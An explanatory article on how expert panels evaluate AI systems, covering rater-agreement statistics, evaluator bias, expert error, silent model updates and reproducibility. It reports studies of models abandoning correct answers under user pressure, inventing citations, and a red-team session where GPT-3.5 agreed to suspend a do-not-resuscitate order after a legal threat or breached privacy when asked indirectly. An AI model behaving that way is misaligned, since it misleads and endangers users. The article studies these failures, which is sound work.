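When raters give scores instead of approving or rejecting, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. The tutorial *Intraclass correlation* defines it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Variance measures how spread out a set of scores is, and is the average squared distance from their mean. For experts who all grade the same answers, one common version is

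ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_rest)

V_answers is the variance from real differences between the answers, V_raters is the variance from some raters being stricter than others, and V_rest is the remaining variance. An ICC of .53 means that 53 percent of the variance in single ratings comes from real differences between the answers.

This was the value for one group in Hallmen and André (2026), *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*. Four school-counseling experts rated the same 24 practice conversations, in which student teachers spoke with people playing parents. The experts judged people rather than AI systems, but the calculation is the same.

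Averaging several ratings cancels some of the error. If one rater's reliability is R, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k similar raters:

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

For the four German experts, this is (4 × 0.53) / (1 + 3 × 0.53) = 2.12 / 2.59, or .82. Each extra rater adds less than the one before. With two raters, the figure would be .69, and with eight it would be only .90.

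*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) suggests that live AI counseling is harder to grade consistently. Fifteen counseling experts rated transcripts of 18 Japanese conversations, generated in April 2024, in which one language model counseled another. The ICC for a single expert was between .20 and .26 on four of the five scales and .03 on the fifth. The experts had no joint training in using the scales, which probably lowered these figures.

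The published reliability of the averages is much higher, at .79 to .84 for the four scales and .30 for the fifth. But these values match what the Spearman-Brown formula gives for 15 raters, and each conversation had only eight to ten. For nine raters, the formula gives about .69 to .76 for the four scales and .22 for the fifth. Kiuchi and colleagues warn against treating the published values as the reliability of the averages they used.

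The fifth scale measured how well the counselor handled a client's arguments against changing. The simulated clients were compliant and hardly ever made such arguments, so the experts had little to judge. By the formula, reaching .80 would require averaging the scores of about 130 experts. Writing simulated clients who resist change would be cheaper than adding experts and would work better.

Adding raters also doesn't resolve a disagreement about standards. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the psychiatrists' single-rater ICCs were .09 to .30, and averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICCs to at most .56. A larger group would have produced an average closer to that of other groups from the same pool, but it would still depend on the mix of strict and lenient psychiatrists in that pool. The psychiatrists also disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts,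 where a mistake could do the most harm, and less about replies on attention deficit disorder.

### When all the scores are close together

A coefficient can be low even when raters give similar scores. Hallmen and André report two groups with nearly the same raw agreement. The school-counseling experts gave the same score 47 percent of the time and were within one point 97 percent of the time. For a group of medical experts, the figures were 42 and 94 percent. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient that corrects for chance, was .52 for the school-counseling experts and .24 for the medical experts. The medical experts had compared their scores on only six conversations, which varied little in quality.

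The ICC formula shows why this happens. Suppose the raters' differences and other errors have a total variance of 0.5. If the answers range from terrible to excellent and have a variance of 1.5, the ICC is 1.5 / 2.0, or .75. If all the answers are good and have a variance of 0.1, the ICC is 0.1 / 0.6, or .17, even though the raters are as precise as before.

This matters for strong AI systems, which may get high marks from every rater. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), a similar coefficient fell to .60 on one scale because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, not because the raters disagreed. A panel with scores like these can't confidently rank the systems, but it may still be right that all of them did well.

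Kappa has the same problem when a flaw is rare. Suppose two experts read 100 replies and each flags five, but only two of the flagged replies are the same. They agree on 94 replies, yet kappa is only .37, because chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5 percent. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives .93 for the same data. The counts are clearer than either statistic: two flaws that both experts saw and six that only one saw.

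AC1 can also help show whether a low kappa comes from real disagreement or from the way kappa is calculated. Afrasyab's two clinicians had an AC1 of .50, barely higher than their kappa of .47, so most of their disagreement was real.

### Different experts, different questions

The kappas and ICCs above come from raters who judged the same material. Live panelists also ask different questions, some easier than others, so published agreement figures probably overstate the consistency of live panels.

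Oral examinations give an idea of the size of this effect. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine* (Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 296 attempts at an examination for intensive-care specialists in Australia and New Zealand. Each candidate assessed two patients and answered questions about them, each time in front of a different pair of examiners. Scores from two examiners who watched the same case correlated at .91, but candidates' scores on the two cases correlated at only .30.

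The .91 is probably too high, because the examiners discussed their scores and could change them before recording them. But the main problem was that the result depended so much on the patient, and better agreement between examiners would not have solved that.

Hoffman and colleagues measured this with generalizability theory, a method that divides the variance of scores among its sources. Differences between candidates accounted for 25 percent of the variance, cases for 63 percent, examiners' strictness for 3.5 percent and other errors for 8 percent. The share for cases includes both how hard a case was and how well it suited the candidate. The reliability of the whole examination was .42, and reaching .80, a common minimum for high-stakes medical examinations, would take 11 cases. On these figures, the reliability of a single case could not exceed .28, however many examiners watched it.

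Examiners had a larger effect in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, which covers 313,593 scores from clinical examinations. They accounted for 15.9 percent of the variance, compared with 11.4 percent for candidates. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, a systematic review, reports that agreement between examiners rose from a kappa of .49 to .82 after training or standardization. It also reports that a reliability of .80 requires 6 to 10 cases or examiners, while *Reliability of a viva assessment of clinical reasoning*, a study of only 15 students, gives a figure of 18.

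The same method works for a panel that questions several AI systems. The following variances are invented for illustration and add up to 1.

| Source | Variance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System | 0.30 | Real differences between the systems |
| Expert | 0.10 | Some experts grade more strictly, or are harder on one system |
| Question | 0.40 | Some questions are harder, or suit one system better |
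| Session | 0.05 | The same questions go better on one occasion than on another |
| Remainder | 0.15 | Everything else |

Two experts who grade the same reply share the system, the question and the session, so their ICC would be 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.75. If each expert asks a different question in a separate session, they share only the system, and the expected correlation between their scores falls to 0.30. The first figure is higher largely because both experts were reacting to the same question, not because they were more careful.

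The reliability of the panel's average depends on how many experts, questions and sessions it covers:

G = V_system / (V_system + V_expert/n_e + V_question/n_q + V_session/n_s + V_rest/n)

Here n_e, n_q and n_s are the numbers of experts, different questions and sessions for each system, and n is the total number of grades.

| Design, for each system | Grades | G |
|---|---|---|
| One expert grades one reply | 1 | .30 |
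| Four experts grade the same reply | 4 | .37 |
| Four experts grade the same five replies from one session | 20 | .65 |
| Four experts each ask and grade five questions of their own in separate sessions | 20 | .82 |

The last two designs need the same number of grades. Experts who ask their own questions agree less with one another, but their average is more reliable because it covers 20 questions instead of five. This fits *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of examinations in German-speaking countries that recommends using several independent examiners, more questions and more time.

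The .82 assumes that all the experts draw their questions from the same broad pool. If one of them asks only about a known weakness, the average will partly reflect that choice. With free questioning, nobody can tell from a low score alone whether the expert is strict or the questions were hard. The fixed core of questions helps separate the two. For the free part, a second expert can grade the stored transcript. If both experts agree on those replies but the panelists' overall scores still differ, the questions or the session are a more likely cause than the grading.

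The formula counts all differences in experts' strictness and questions' difficulty as error, which is right if the panel compares a system with a pass mark. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) also uses a second coefficient for rankings, which leaves out anything that affects every subject equally. For example, a strict expert who grades all the systems does not change their order. But if the systems face different questions, differences in difficulty can change the order, so the panel must count them as error.

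### Agreement and accuracy

All these coefficients measure reliability, which is how far scores would stay the same with other raters or questions, but not validity, which is whether the scores reflect what the panel says they measure. Afrasyab's four AI judges unanimously approved 31 of the 50 replies, but the stricter clinician rejected eight of those and the more lenient one rejected five.

A grader can also score consistently and still differ from experts. Kiuchi and colleagues had four AI systems grade each counseling conversation three times. The systems' overall-quality scores were moderately to highly repeatable, with ICCs of .51 to .82. But on average, each system scored the conversations 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than the experts did on a five-point scale. Human panelists can share an error too, for instance if they all learned the same outdated fact.

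Low reliability limits how valid a set of scores can be. In the standard theory of measurement error, a score's correlation with any other measure cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. For one of the German experts that limit is √0.53, or .73, and for the average of all four it is .91. But the limit applies to scores across many answers and doesn't determine whether a particular finding is true. The pharmacist's score of 1, for example, lowers the panel's agreement even though the dose is dangerous.

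To test validity, the panel needs evidence other than its own opinions. Organizers can mix replies with confirmed errors, like those suggested for practice, into the set that panelists grade. If the panelists agree on nearly every reply but miss the errors in four of ten planted ones, their agreement is no reason to trust the verdict. Where the subject allows it, organizers can also check findings against a calculation, a computer-checked proof or an experiment.

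## How evaluators bias the result

Evaluators can agree on a verdict and still be wrong, because their behavior may have influenced the answers they judged. The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, the former mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked the questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. Thousands of people watched for a signal and found none. Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made fraud unlikely.

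In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined the horse Clever Hans and reported that they found no trick. In his introduction to Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911), Stumpf explains that they meant to decide only whether anyone was helping the horse on purpose. They also ruled out the unintentional signals that trainers already knew. Many people took the report to mean that the horse could think.

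Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst then compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not. To test addition, for example, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so a tired or restless horse would have done badly in both.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
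|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98 percent of 42 | 8 percent of 49 |
| Finding a named word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans also needed to see the questioner. He got 50 of 56 answers right when he could, but only 2 of 35 when large blinders blocked his view. Pfungst eventually spotted the signal. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they raised their heads a little, and he stopped. They didn't know they were moving. By making the same movements deliberately, Pfungst could get whatever answer he wanted.

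Von Osten's own tests had seemed to confirm his false theory that Hans could hear questions he only thought, unless something blocked the sound. In 20 tests with the supposed sound blocked, 95 percent of the answers were wrong. In 28 tests without the block, every answer was right. But when Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans sometimes answered correctly with the sound "blocked", and did just as well when Pfungst did not think the question at all. Von Osten's expectations had probably changed his movements, which then changed Hans's answers.

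### Follow-up questions that contain the answer

In a text conversation, a panelist's wording can give away as much to a language model as a visible head movement would. Tran (2026) measured this in *Not One Belief* by separating the effect of an objection from that of any answer the user suggests. In the main example, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. Tran then tried different follow-ups on the same first answers.

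| Follow-up | Wrong answers corrected, of 81 | Right answers lost, of 119 | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 | 57.0 percent |
| Says the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 | 30.0 percent |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | 83.0 percent |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5 percent |

A panelist who accidentally revealed the right answer would have seen accuracy rise from 59.5 to 83 percent and might have credited the model with correcting itself. Hedging the answer with "I think it's" raised accuracy about as much as stating it outright.

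Tran also followed the 81 wrong answers over several more turns. Asking for the answer repeatedly had corrected only three by the tenth turn, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Stating the right answer in the third turn corrected 75 to 95 percent of them, depending on the phrasing.

An expert who is usually right could make a model look better than it is, even if the model rarely accepts wrong suggestions. Microsoft's Phi-4 dropped a right answer on only 8 of 200 questions when the user argued for a wrong one, but it corrected 50 wrong answers when the user supplied the right one. The models tested were small and the questions had short factual answers, so the rates will differ for a leading system on research problems.

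The simplest control is neutral wording. In the earlier example of a medical test, asking "Which facts does your answer depend on?" avoids revealing what the system overlooked, unlike "Doesn't that depend on how common the disease is?" Grammar may matter too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed how sycophantic models appeared. Neutral questions take longer because the system may answer at length without addressing the doubtful point. If the panelist has to give a hint, the report should count what follows as an assisted answer.

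Pfungst controlled for this by using a questioner who did not know the answer. On a panel, one expert can write the question and a reference answer, a colleague can conduct the conversation without seeing the reference, and the first expert can grade the transcript afterwards. This takes two people per conversation. It also loses much of the benefit of live questioning, because a colleague who doesn't know the answer may miss the mistake that most needs a follow-up.

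A compromise is to have an informed questioner and an uninformed one each ask the same questions, perhaps ten, in separate new conversations. If the system does much better with the informed questioner, someone should check those transcripts for hints. The gap alone does not prove that the questioner gave hints, because an expert may instead have clarified an ambiguous question.

### Objections from an expert

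An expert can also talk a system out of a correct answer. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on 500 medical questions over 1.2 million trials. In half of the conditions, the model first answered correctly, and then a simulated user contradicted it with a false claim. The user said they were a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson. A physician had checked the false claims for plausibility.

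The models gave way to physicians in 9.0 percent of these trials and to laypeople in 5.1 percent. After allowing for differences between questions and models, the researchers estimated that the odds of giving way were 2.62 times as high with physicians as with laypeople. The models varied greatly, with a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 giving way to physicians 20.8 percent of the time and GPT-OSS-120B only 0.5 percent.

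Invented sources made the user less persuasive at this stage. The models gave way in 8.7 percent of trials when the user cited nothing, and in 5.7 percent when the user cited several fake guidelines. The models' written reasoning suggests they examined the evidence more closely once they had committed to an answer. A confident expert who cites nothing may therefore do more harm than one who offers bad references. The choice of question mattered more than the choice of model, so a panel that disputes only three or four answers could easily get an unrepresentative result.

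Managers may have similar influence. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four commercial models flawed instructions from a manager. Some models challenged the instructions, while others went along with them.

Newer models generally resist repeated pressure better than older ones, but there are exceptions. Alnasser and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models reversed their answers about 46 percent of the time when asked "are you sure?". In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), models faced several rounds of challenges to correct answers. GPT-5.1 averaged 98.9 percent accuracy over those rounds, GPT-5.2 96.3 percent and the older GPT-4o 91.3 percent. Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy, at 94.9 percent, but averaged only 86.3 percent under pressure.

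A single challenge may not reveal how a model responds to repeated ones. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes five turns of growing skepticism about climate science. A Mistral model that had not reacted to a single skeptical message became more assertive as the pressure built up, while a Qwen model became less firm about the facts. A panel should therefore report each original answer and how many times it challenged that answer.

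Challenges can raise or lower a system's score, and *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a formula for the net effect. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, k the share of right answers that the model abandons when challenged, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Accuracy then changes by

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

Challenging a model's answers raises its accuracy only if its initial accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects when challenged and k is the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones. When the user told Tran's model that it was wrong, c was 12/81 and k was 71/119, which puts the break-even point at about 20 percent. The model started at 59.5 percent, so challenging every answer lowered its accuracy to 30 percent.

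But an expert usually objects only to answers that look wrong, so the objection hints that the answer is wrong. If a user had challenged only the 81 wrong answers, Tran's model would have corrected 12 of them without spoiling any right answers, and its accuracy would have risen to 65.5 percent. The model would then have looked receptive to criticism instead of easily confused.

To avoid this, the panel can choose at random which answers to dispute, and use the same objection whether the answer is right or wrong. Panelists should leave out their credentials unless they want to test the effect of credentials. Random selection means that many objections go to answers nobody doubts, which leaves less time for real suspicions. In a short session, it may be enough to follow these rules in the fixed core and let panelists object freely afterwards.

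### Wording that hides a fault

Bias can also enter when the panel judges a reply, even if nobody influenced the reply itself. A pleasant manner can draw attention away from what a reply does. Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. They told it to write as a close friend in some replies and as a therapist in others. Both versions comforted people more than the standard version did. The friend version agreed more with the user's view of events and offered fewer alternative interpretations, while the therapist version did the opposite. Members of the public rated the two about equally helpful.

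The two versions differed in content as well as wording, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording. A cleaner experiment would give evaluators the same claims in confident and hesitant language.

A panel can reduce the influence of a reply's style by listing the reply's main claims and checking each one before anyone gives an overall grade. This is slow, since a reply with twelve claims takes an hour to check at five minutes per claim. Organizers can instead put all replies into the same format, but an editor who trims a reply may remove an error or an important warning. Editors also should not tone down excessive confidence, because it can itself be a fault.

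### Expectations about a named system

A panelist who knows that an answer comes from a famous model may trust it too readily, or search harder for mistakes. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings made with and without this knowledge at a hospital in Israel. Five physicians each brought five real clinical dilemmas to GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and OpenEvidence, a system built for medicine. They could ask each system up to ten questions per dilemma, then rated their satisfaction with the final response on a 5-point scale.

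In the second stage, the same physicians submitted 25 new dilemmas. Researchers put these to the three systems, and a person who had searched the literature without AI provided a fourth response. The physicians received all four responses in a similar layout and style, without knowing the source of each. Median satisfaction with the AI responses was 4.0 in both stages (p = 0.90).

The matching medians don't rule out an effect of blinding, because other things also changed between the stages. The second stage used new dilemmas, and researchers did the prompting. In the first stage, the physicians had written their own prompts and could steer the conversation toward what they needed. If knowing the system's name had raised ratings by half a point in the first stage, and easier dilemmas had raised them by the same amount in the second, the medians would still have matched. The blinded stage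 also always came second, after the physicians had gained experience with the systems.

The study was also small. The researchers calculated that it could detect a difference of about half a point if ratings typically varied by 1 point around their mean. Detecting a quarter-point difference would take about four times as many dilemmas.

About 65 percent of the works that o1 cited did not exist, while OpenEvidence invented none, yet the physicians were no less satisfied with o1. Across the AI responses, satisfaction had only weak and inconsistent links to citation quality. Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without enough checking. But the questionnaire covered matters such as clarity, relevance and length, not whether the physicians had looked up a reference, so their ratings may have measured something other than citation quality.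 The models are now old, and the study did not assess whether the medical advice was correct.

Organizers could isolate the effect of a system's name by giving every panelist the same stored answers and randomly choosing which ones carry the name. Each answer would need at least two graders, one who sees the name and one who doesn't, and no grader could have taken part in the original conversation.

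Including comparison responses without revealing their source is an easier way to check the whole panel. In the blinded stage, the physicians rated the human-written responses higher for reliability, new information and clarity, although the overall medians were the same. Without those responses, readers would have had nothing to compare a rating of 4.0 with. Writing them takes work, however, and people can't reply as fast as a chatbot, so human comparisons work best with stored answers.

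In a live session, an older model can serve as the hidden comparison. The panelist questions both models through the same plain interface, without knowing which is newer. Adding the second model roughly doubles the questioning time. If the older model scores just as well, the questions may be too easy, or the panel may be rewarding fluent prose. Experienced users may also recognize a model by its style, so after grading, panelists should guess which model they questioned. If most guess correctly, the blinding has failed.

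### Stakes and selective reporting

Some evaluators want a particular result. A radiologist may dislike the idea of software doing part of the job, and a professor who has built a course around a chatbot may not want to find it unreliable. These motives can remain even when the panel has dealt with financial conflicts of interest. Ben Shitrit and colleagues found no correlation between a related attitude, resistance to change, and satisfaction. With only five physicians, though, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a strong relationship.

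Von Osten's tests with blinders show how a person's stake in the result can affect the count. He first agreed only to small blinders, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether his horse, Hans, had seen the questioner. Hans got 24 percent right when he clearly had not seen the questioner and 72 percent right in the doubtful trials. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as trials without sight, which raised the success rate without sight from 24 to 53 percent, enough to suggest that Hans didn't need to see anyone.

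Evaluators can also bias the result through how they score ambiguous replies. Suppose 60 of 100 replies are clearly right, 15 are clearly wrong and 25 are vague. An admirer of the system can count the vague replies as right and report 85 percent success, while a critic can count them as wrong and report 60 percent. The panel should decide how to treat vague replies before it sees any, and publish all three counts.

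The choice of examples can mislead even when every example is genuine. A report that describes five spectacular failures in detail will leave a poor impression of a system that answered 195 other questions well. Five impressive successes can also hide a high failure rate. Selecting the questions has a similar effect. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems and deliberately kept problems that the systems could solve. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49. If the test had included only problems that GPT-6 Astra failed to solve, it would have had one problem and the system would have scored zero.

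Predictions written beforehand limit this freedom. Tran recorded two before collecting any data. One was that the model's stated confidence would rise when a user argued for a wrong answer, but it fell. The other prediction also failed. Tran reported both failures and labeled most of the later findings exploratory. For two follow-up studies, he decided in advance that it would count against his conclusion for a model if any message that did not contain the answer corrected at least 15 percent of that model's persistent errors.

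A panel can write similar predictions, such as "the system will accept at least three of ten false premises". This takes perhaps half an hour per panelist, and the predictions may be dull or wrong. They also can't cover surprises, which are often the reason for holding a live session. Panelists can still report a surprise once they have retested it, as in the free part of the 60-minute plan.

### When the expert is wrong

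The panel may also mistake a correct answer for an error. Chandra and colleagues collected their problems from specialists, who also supplied the solutions. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. They first judged that GPT-6 Astra had failed several problems besides the one it finally missed. When they checked with the specialists, the original solutions to those problems turned out to contain subtle errors, and in every case the corrected solution matched the AI system's answer.

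Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed 98 expert-written questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They traced 86 cases to a flawed question or reference solution, 4 to the grading software, and only 8 to mistakes by the model.

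A live panel is probably at least as prone to such errors, because its members have minutes rather than days to judge an answer and no written solution to compare with their own view. An expert who calls a correct answer wrong may then press the system until it agrees, and record that agreement as confirmation.

Both reviews mainly examined answers that seemed wrong, which can raise a system's score but rarely lower it. An answer that matches a faulty solution gets full credit without being checked again. This probably did not happen often in TheoPhysEval, because the answers are hard to guess. But some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so a specialist and a system could have made the same mistake.

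An independent check should include some answers that everyone accepted. The second expert should solve the question before reading the two proposed answers, and should not be told which one came from the AI system. If the check finds no errors in 20 randomly chosen accepted answers, up to about 15 percent of the rest could still be wrong, by the rule of three.

This is the most expensive of the controls. GPT-6 Astra cost less than $3 per problem in TheoPhysEval, while a second human solution to all 50 problems could take up to about 50 days of leading experts' time, and longer if the checkers came from neighboring fields. Even a panel with enough money may not find qualified checkers. Ansari and colleagues reviewed only 56 of the 70 challenges in CritPt, another physics benchmark, because they could not find enough people with the right expertise. A panel with a small budget should first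 check the findings that would change its verdict, then spend what is left on checking a random sample of accepted answers.

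## Why a session is hard to repeat

Two careful panels that avoid these biases may still disagree about the same system. Suppose one panel reports in March that a system answered 6 of 20 questions about medicines badly, and another reports in June that it answered only 2 badly. The system may have improved, but its answers also vary at random, and the developer may have changed something without announcing it. The June panel also had different members, and its conversations probably went differently after the first unexpected reply.

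### Random variation

A language model writes a reply piece by piece, choosing each from several likely options. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. Even at a temperature of zero, which should make replies repeatable, the same question often gets different replies. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The variation came from the way servers process requests in batches. Special software made all 1,000 replies identical, but this kind of setup slows a system by about a third. Commercial services don't guarantee identical replies.

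Raising the temperature makes replies vary much more. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave about 24 distinct replies per 100 repeats of the same prompt at temperature zero, while at 0.7 almost every reply was different.

New wording matters to a panel only if it changes the verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two figures from 2023, 2.8 and 7.0 percent, for how often one version of a model disagreed with itself when asked again. The rate is much higher for questions that a system sometimes gets right. If it fails a question with probability q, two independent attempts lead to different verdicts with probability

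D = 2q(1 − q)

If a system fails a question 30 percent of the time, two teams that each ask it once will get different results 42 percent of the time, even though nothing has changed. Random variation can also affect a study's overall result. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that conclusions changed when researchers varied only the sample of answers they drew.

### Silent updates

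*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves. The developer may retrain the model, or may change only its hidden instructions, its safety filters or the rule that decides which model answers a request. The paper examines what nine AI providers publish. All nine give their models versioned names, but none lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one described in the safety evaluation. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while changing the model behind it across ten documented releases. None of the seven providers with both a chatbot and a programming interface discloses which dated version runs the chatbot, so panelists who use the chatbot can't record the exact version.

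In an early measurement, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 percent in March 2023 to 51 percent in June. This was partly because GPT-4 had become less responsive to prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5 got much better at the task over the same months.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares an August test of ChatGPT-5 with one from October, both run through the programming interface. In August the model showed roughly ten times as many harmful behaviors as helpful ones, and in October the ratio was about the reverse. Different teams ran the two tests, which could explain some of the change. But GPT-4o scored about the same both times, so the reversal probably came mostly from ChatGPT-5.

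In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated his own audit, so a change of team could not explain any difference in the results. In September 2025 he had four models decide whether to invest in a startup, and varied only the founder's name and university. A year later, two of the models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the service he had used. The fourth kept its name and still favored founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

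Facchini found the bias toward elite universities in every model he tested, including the replacements. A panel's general finding may likewise still hold after its exact numbers no longer do, though this is less likely for a flaw that only one model has. Facchini also found that providers promise at most six months' notice before retiring a model, and that they gave less notice than promised in both cases he could check. If a second panel takes a year to organize, the original model may no longer be available.

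### A different evaluator

New panelists change a result because they ask different questions and judge the answers by different standards, which are two of the variance components discussed earlier. Standards alone can matter a lot, as in the study by Itzhak and colleagues. On the original programming prompts, the simulated advanced user preferred GPT-5.1 to a smaller model in 91 percent of comparisons, while the simulated beginner hardly ever did. Real experts in one field would probably differ less, since these profiles were written to represent people with different needs.

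Two panels can separate these causes in the same way as two panelists, by grading each other's transcripts.

### Branching conversations

If a panelist has three plausible follow-ups after each reply, five replies lead to 3⁵, or 243, possible conversations. Even with the same panelist and model, one unexpected early answer can make two sessions diverge.

A second team can't avoid this by sending the old questions to a new model in the old order, because each follow-up responded to what the original system had just written. The physician in the earlier example chose the second question because the explanation had left out how rare the disease was. If a new model mentioned the rarity at once, the old follow-up would be easy, and the physician would have asked about something else. By the definition Xuan and colleagues use, the replay is no longer interactive, because the new model's replies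 don't affect which questions come next.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of replaying messages. In its benchmark, a simulated user reacts to the model's replies while the conversation grows more demanding. In one scenario, a beginner's spreadsheet gradually turns into a large business system, and the user then asks for a plan to build it in a couple of months. The model passes if it objects to the deadline.

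The researchers picked cases in which one model had passed and another had failed. When they gave the failing model the simulated user's messages from the successful conversation, 45.8 percent of the failures became passes. When they gave the passing model the messages from the failed conversation, 54.2 percent of the passes became failures. Replaying messages from a model's own earlier conversation changed only 3.6 percent of verdicts, so random variation explains little of the effect. The rates would be lower in a sample that included cases where both models got the same verdict, and human questioners may behave differently from simulated ones.

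Recorded follow-up questions can stop making sense when a model's first answer differs from the original one, so some benchmark designers avoid replaying them. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) instead gives every model the same conversation history and scores only the next reply. This makes the comparison fair, but each model has to continue from replies it did not write.

Old questions can also make a new model look better than it is. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) reports that a set of fixed test conversations exposed almost no failures in newer models within a year of the set's release, while questions adapted to the models' replies still exposed some.

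### A medical session and its reuse

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) shows what a later team can and can't recover from a session. The researchers brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals, and seated at least one clinician and one computer scientist at each table. Participants wrote difficult but realistic requests, using invented patient notes or their own scenarios. They could not add artificial commands, such as telling the model to be racist.

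This produced 376 prompts. The researchers ran each one once on three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023. In September 2024 they ran the same prompts on GPT-4o, which had come out after the event. Six medical students reviewed the 1,504 responses. Two of them read each response, and a third settled disagreements. They marked a response as inappropriate if it was unsafe, breached privacy, contained a factual error or was biased.

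| Version | Inappropriate responses, of 376 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97 | 25.8 percent |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 16.5 percent |
| GPT-4 with internet access | 67 | 17.8 percent |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 20.4 percent |
| All | 303 | 20.1 percent |

About half of the inappropriate responses contained factual errors, and many took time to verify. One response cited three real papers, none of which supported its advice. The participants also found that models often refused a direct request but complied with an indirect one. For example, a model would answer that it is not acceptable to leave a patient's health information in a public place, but it would write a letter with a cancer diagnosis for the lobby of the patient's workplace.

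Reusing the prompts preserved this knowledge. Anyone can run the published prompts, including sets that differ only in the patient's race or gender, on a new model and sort the responses into the same four categories. GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4 on these prompts, but the gap was only 15 responses and could be due to chance.

Reusing the prompts on GPT-4o left out how the participants would have reacted to its answers. In one conversation, a participant posed as the son or daughter of an 89-year-old cancer patient and asked the chatbot, which was playing the oncologist, to cancel the patient's do-not-resuscitate order. GPT-3.5 promised to consult the team, then agreed to suspend the order for the night after the participant threatened to sue the hospital. If a newer model had explained at the start why relatives can't simply overrule the patient, a good questioner would have tried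 a different argument. GPT-4o may also have had new weaknesses that nobody looked for, because the participants wrote their prompts for models ten months older.

Chang and colleagues report that 21.5 percent of GPT-3.5's appropriate responses became inappropriate in updated models. That figure is 81 prompts as a share of all 376. GPT-3.5 answered only 279 prompts appropriately, so 29 percent of its appropriate responses became inappropriate in at least one later version.

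Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because each version answered each prompt only once. Suppose every version had a 10 percent chance of responding badly to each prompt. Then about 27 percent (1 − 0.9³) of the prompts that GPT-3.5 answered well would still get at least one bad response from the three later versions, even though all the versions were equally good. Collecting several responses per prompt would have shown which reversals were real.

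### Benchmarks also depend on the set-up

Results can be hard to repeat even when the tasks are fixed. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter. With the standard software, the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it explores an environment. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

The two scores also used different reasoning settings, but the software made a much bigger difference. According to ARC Prize, the adapter score was 98.6 percent at the maximum setting and 96.7 percent with reasoning turned off.

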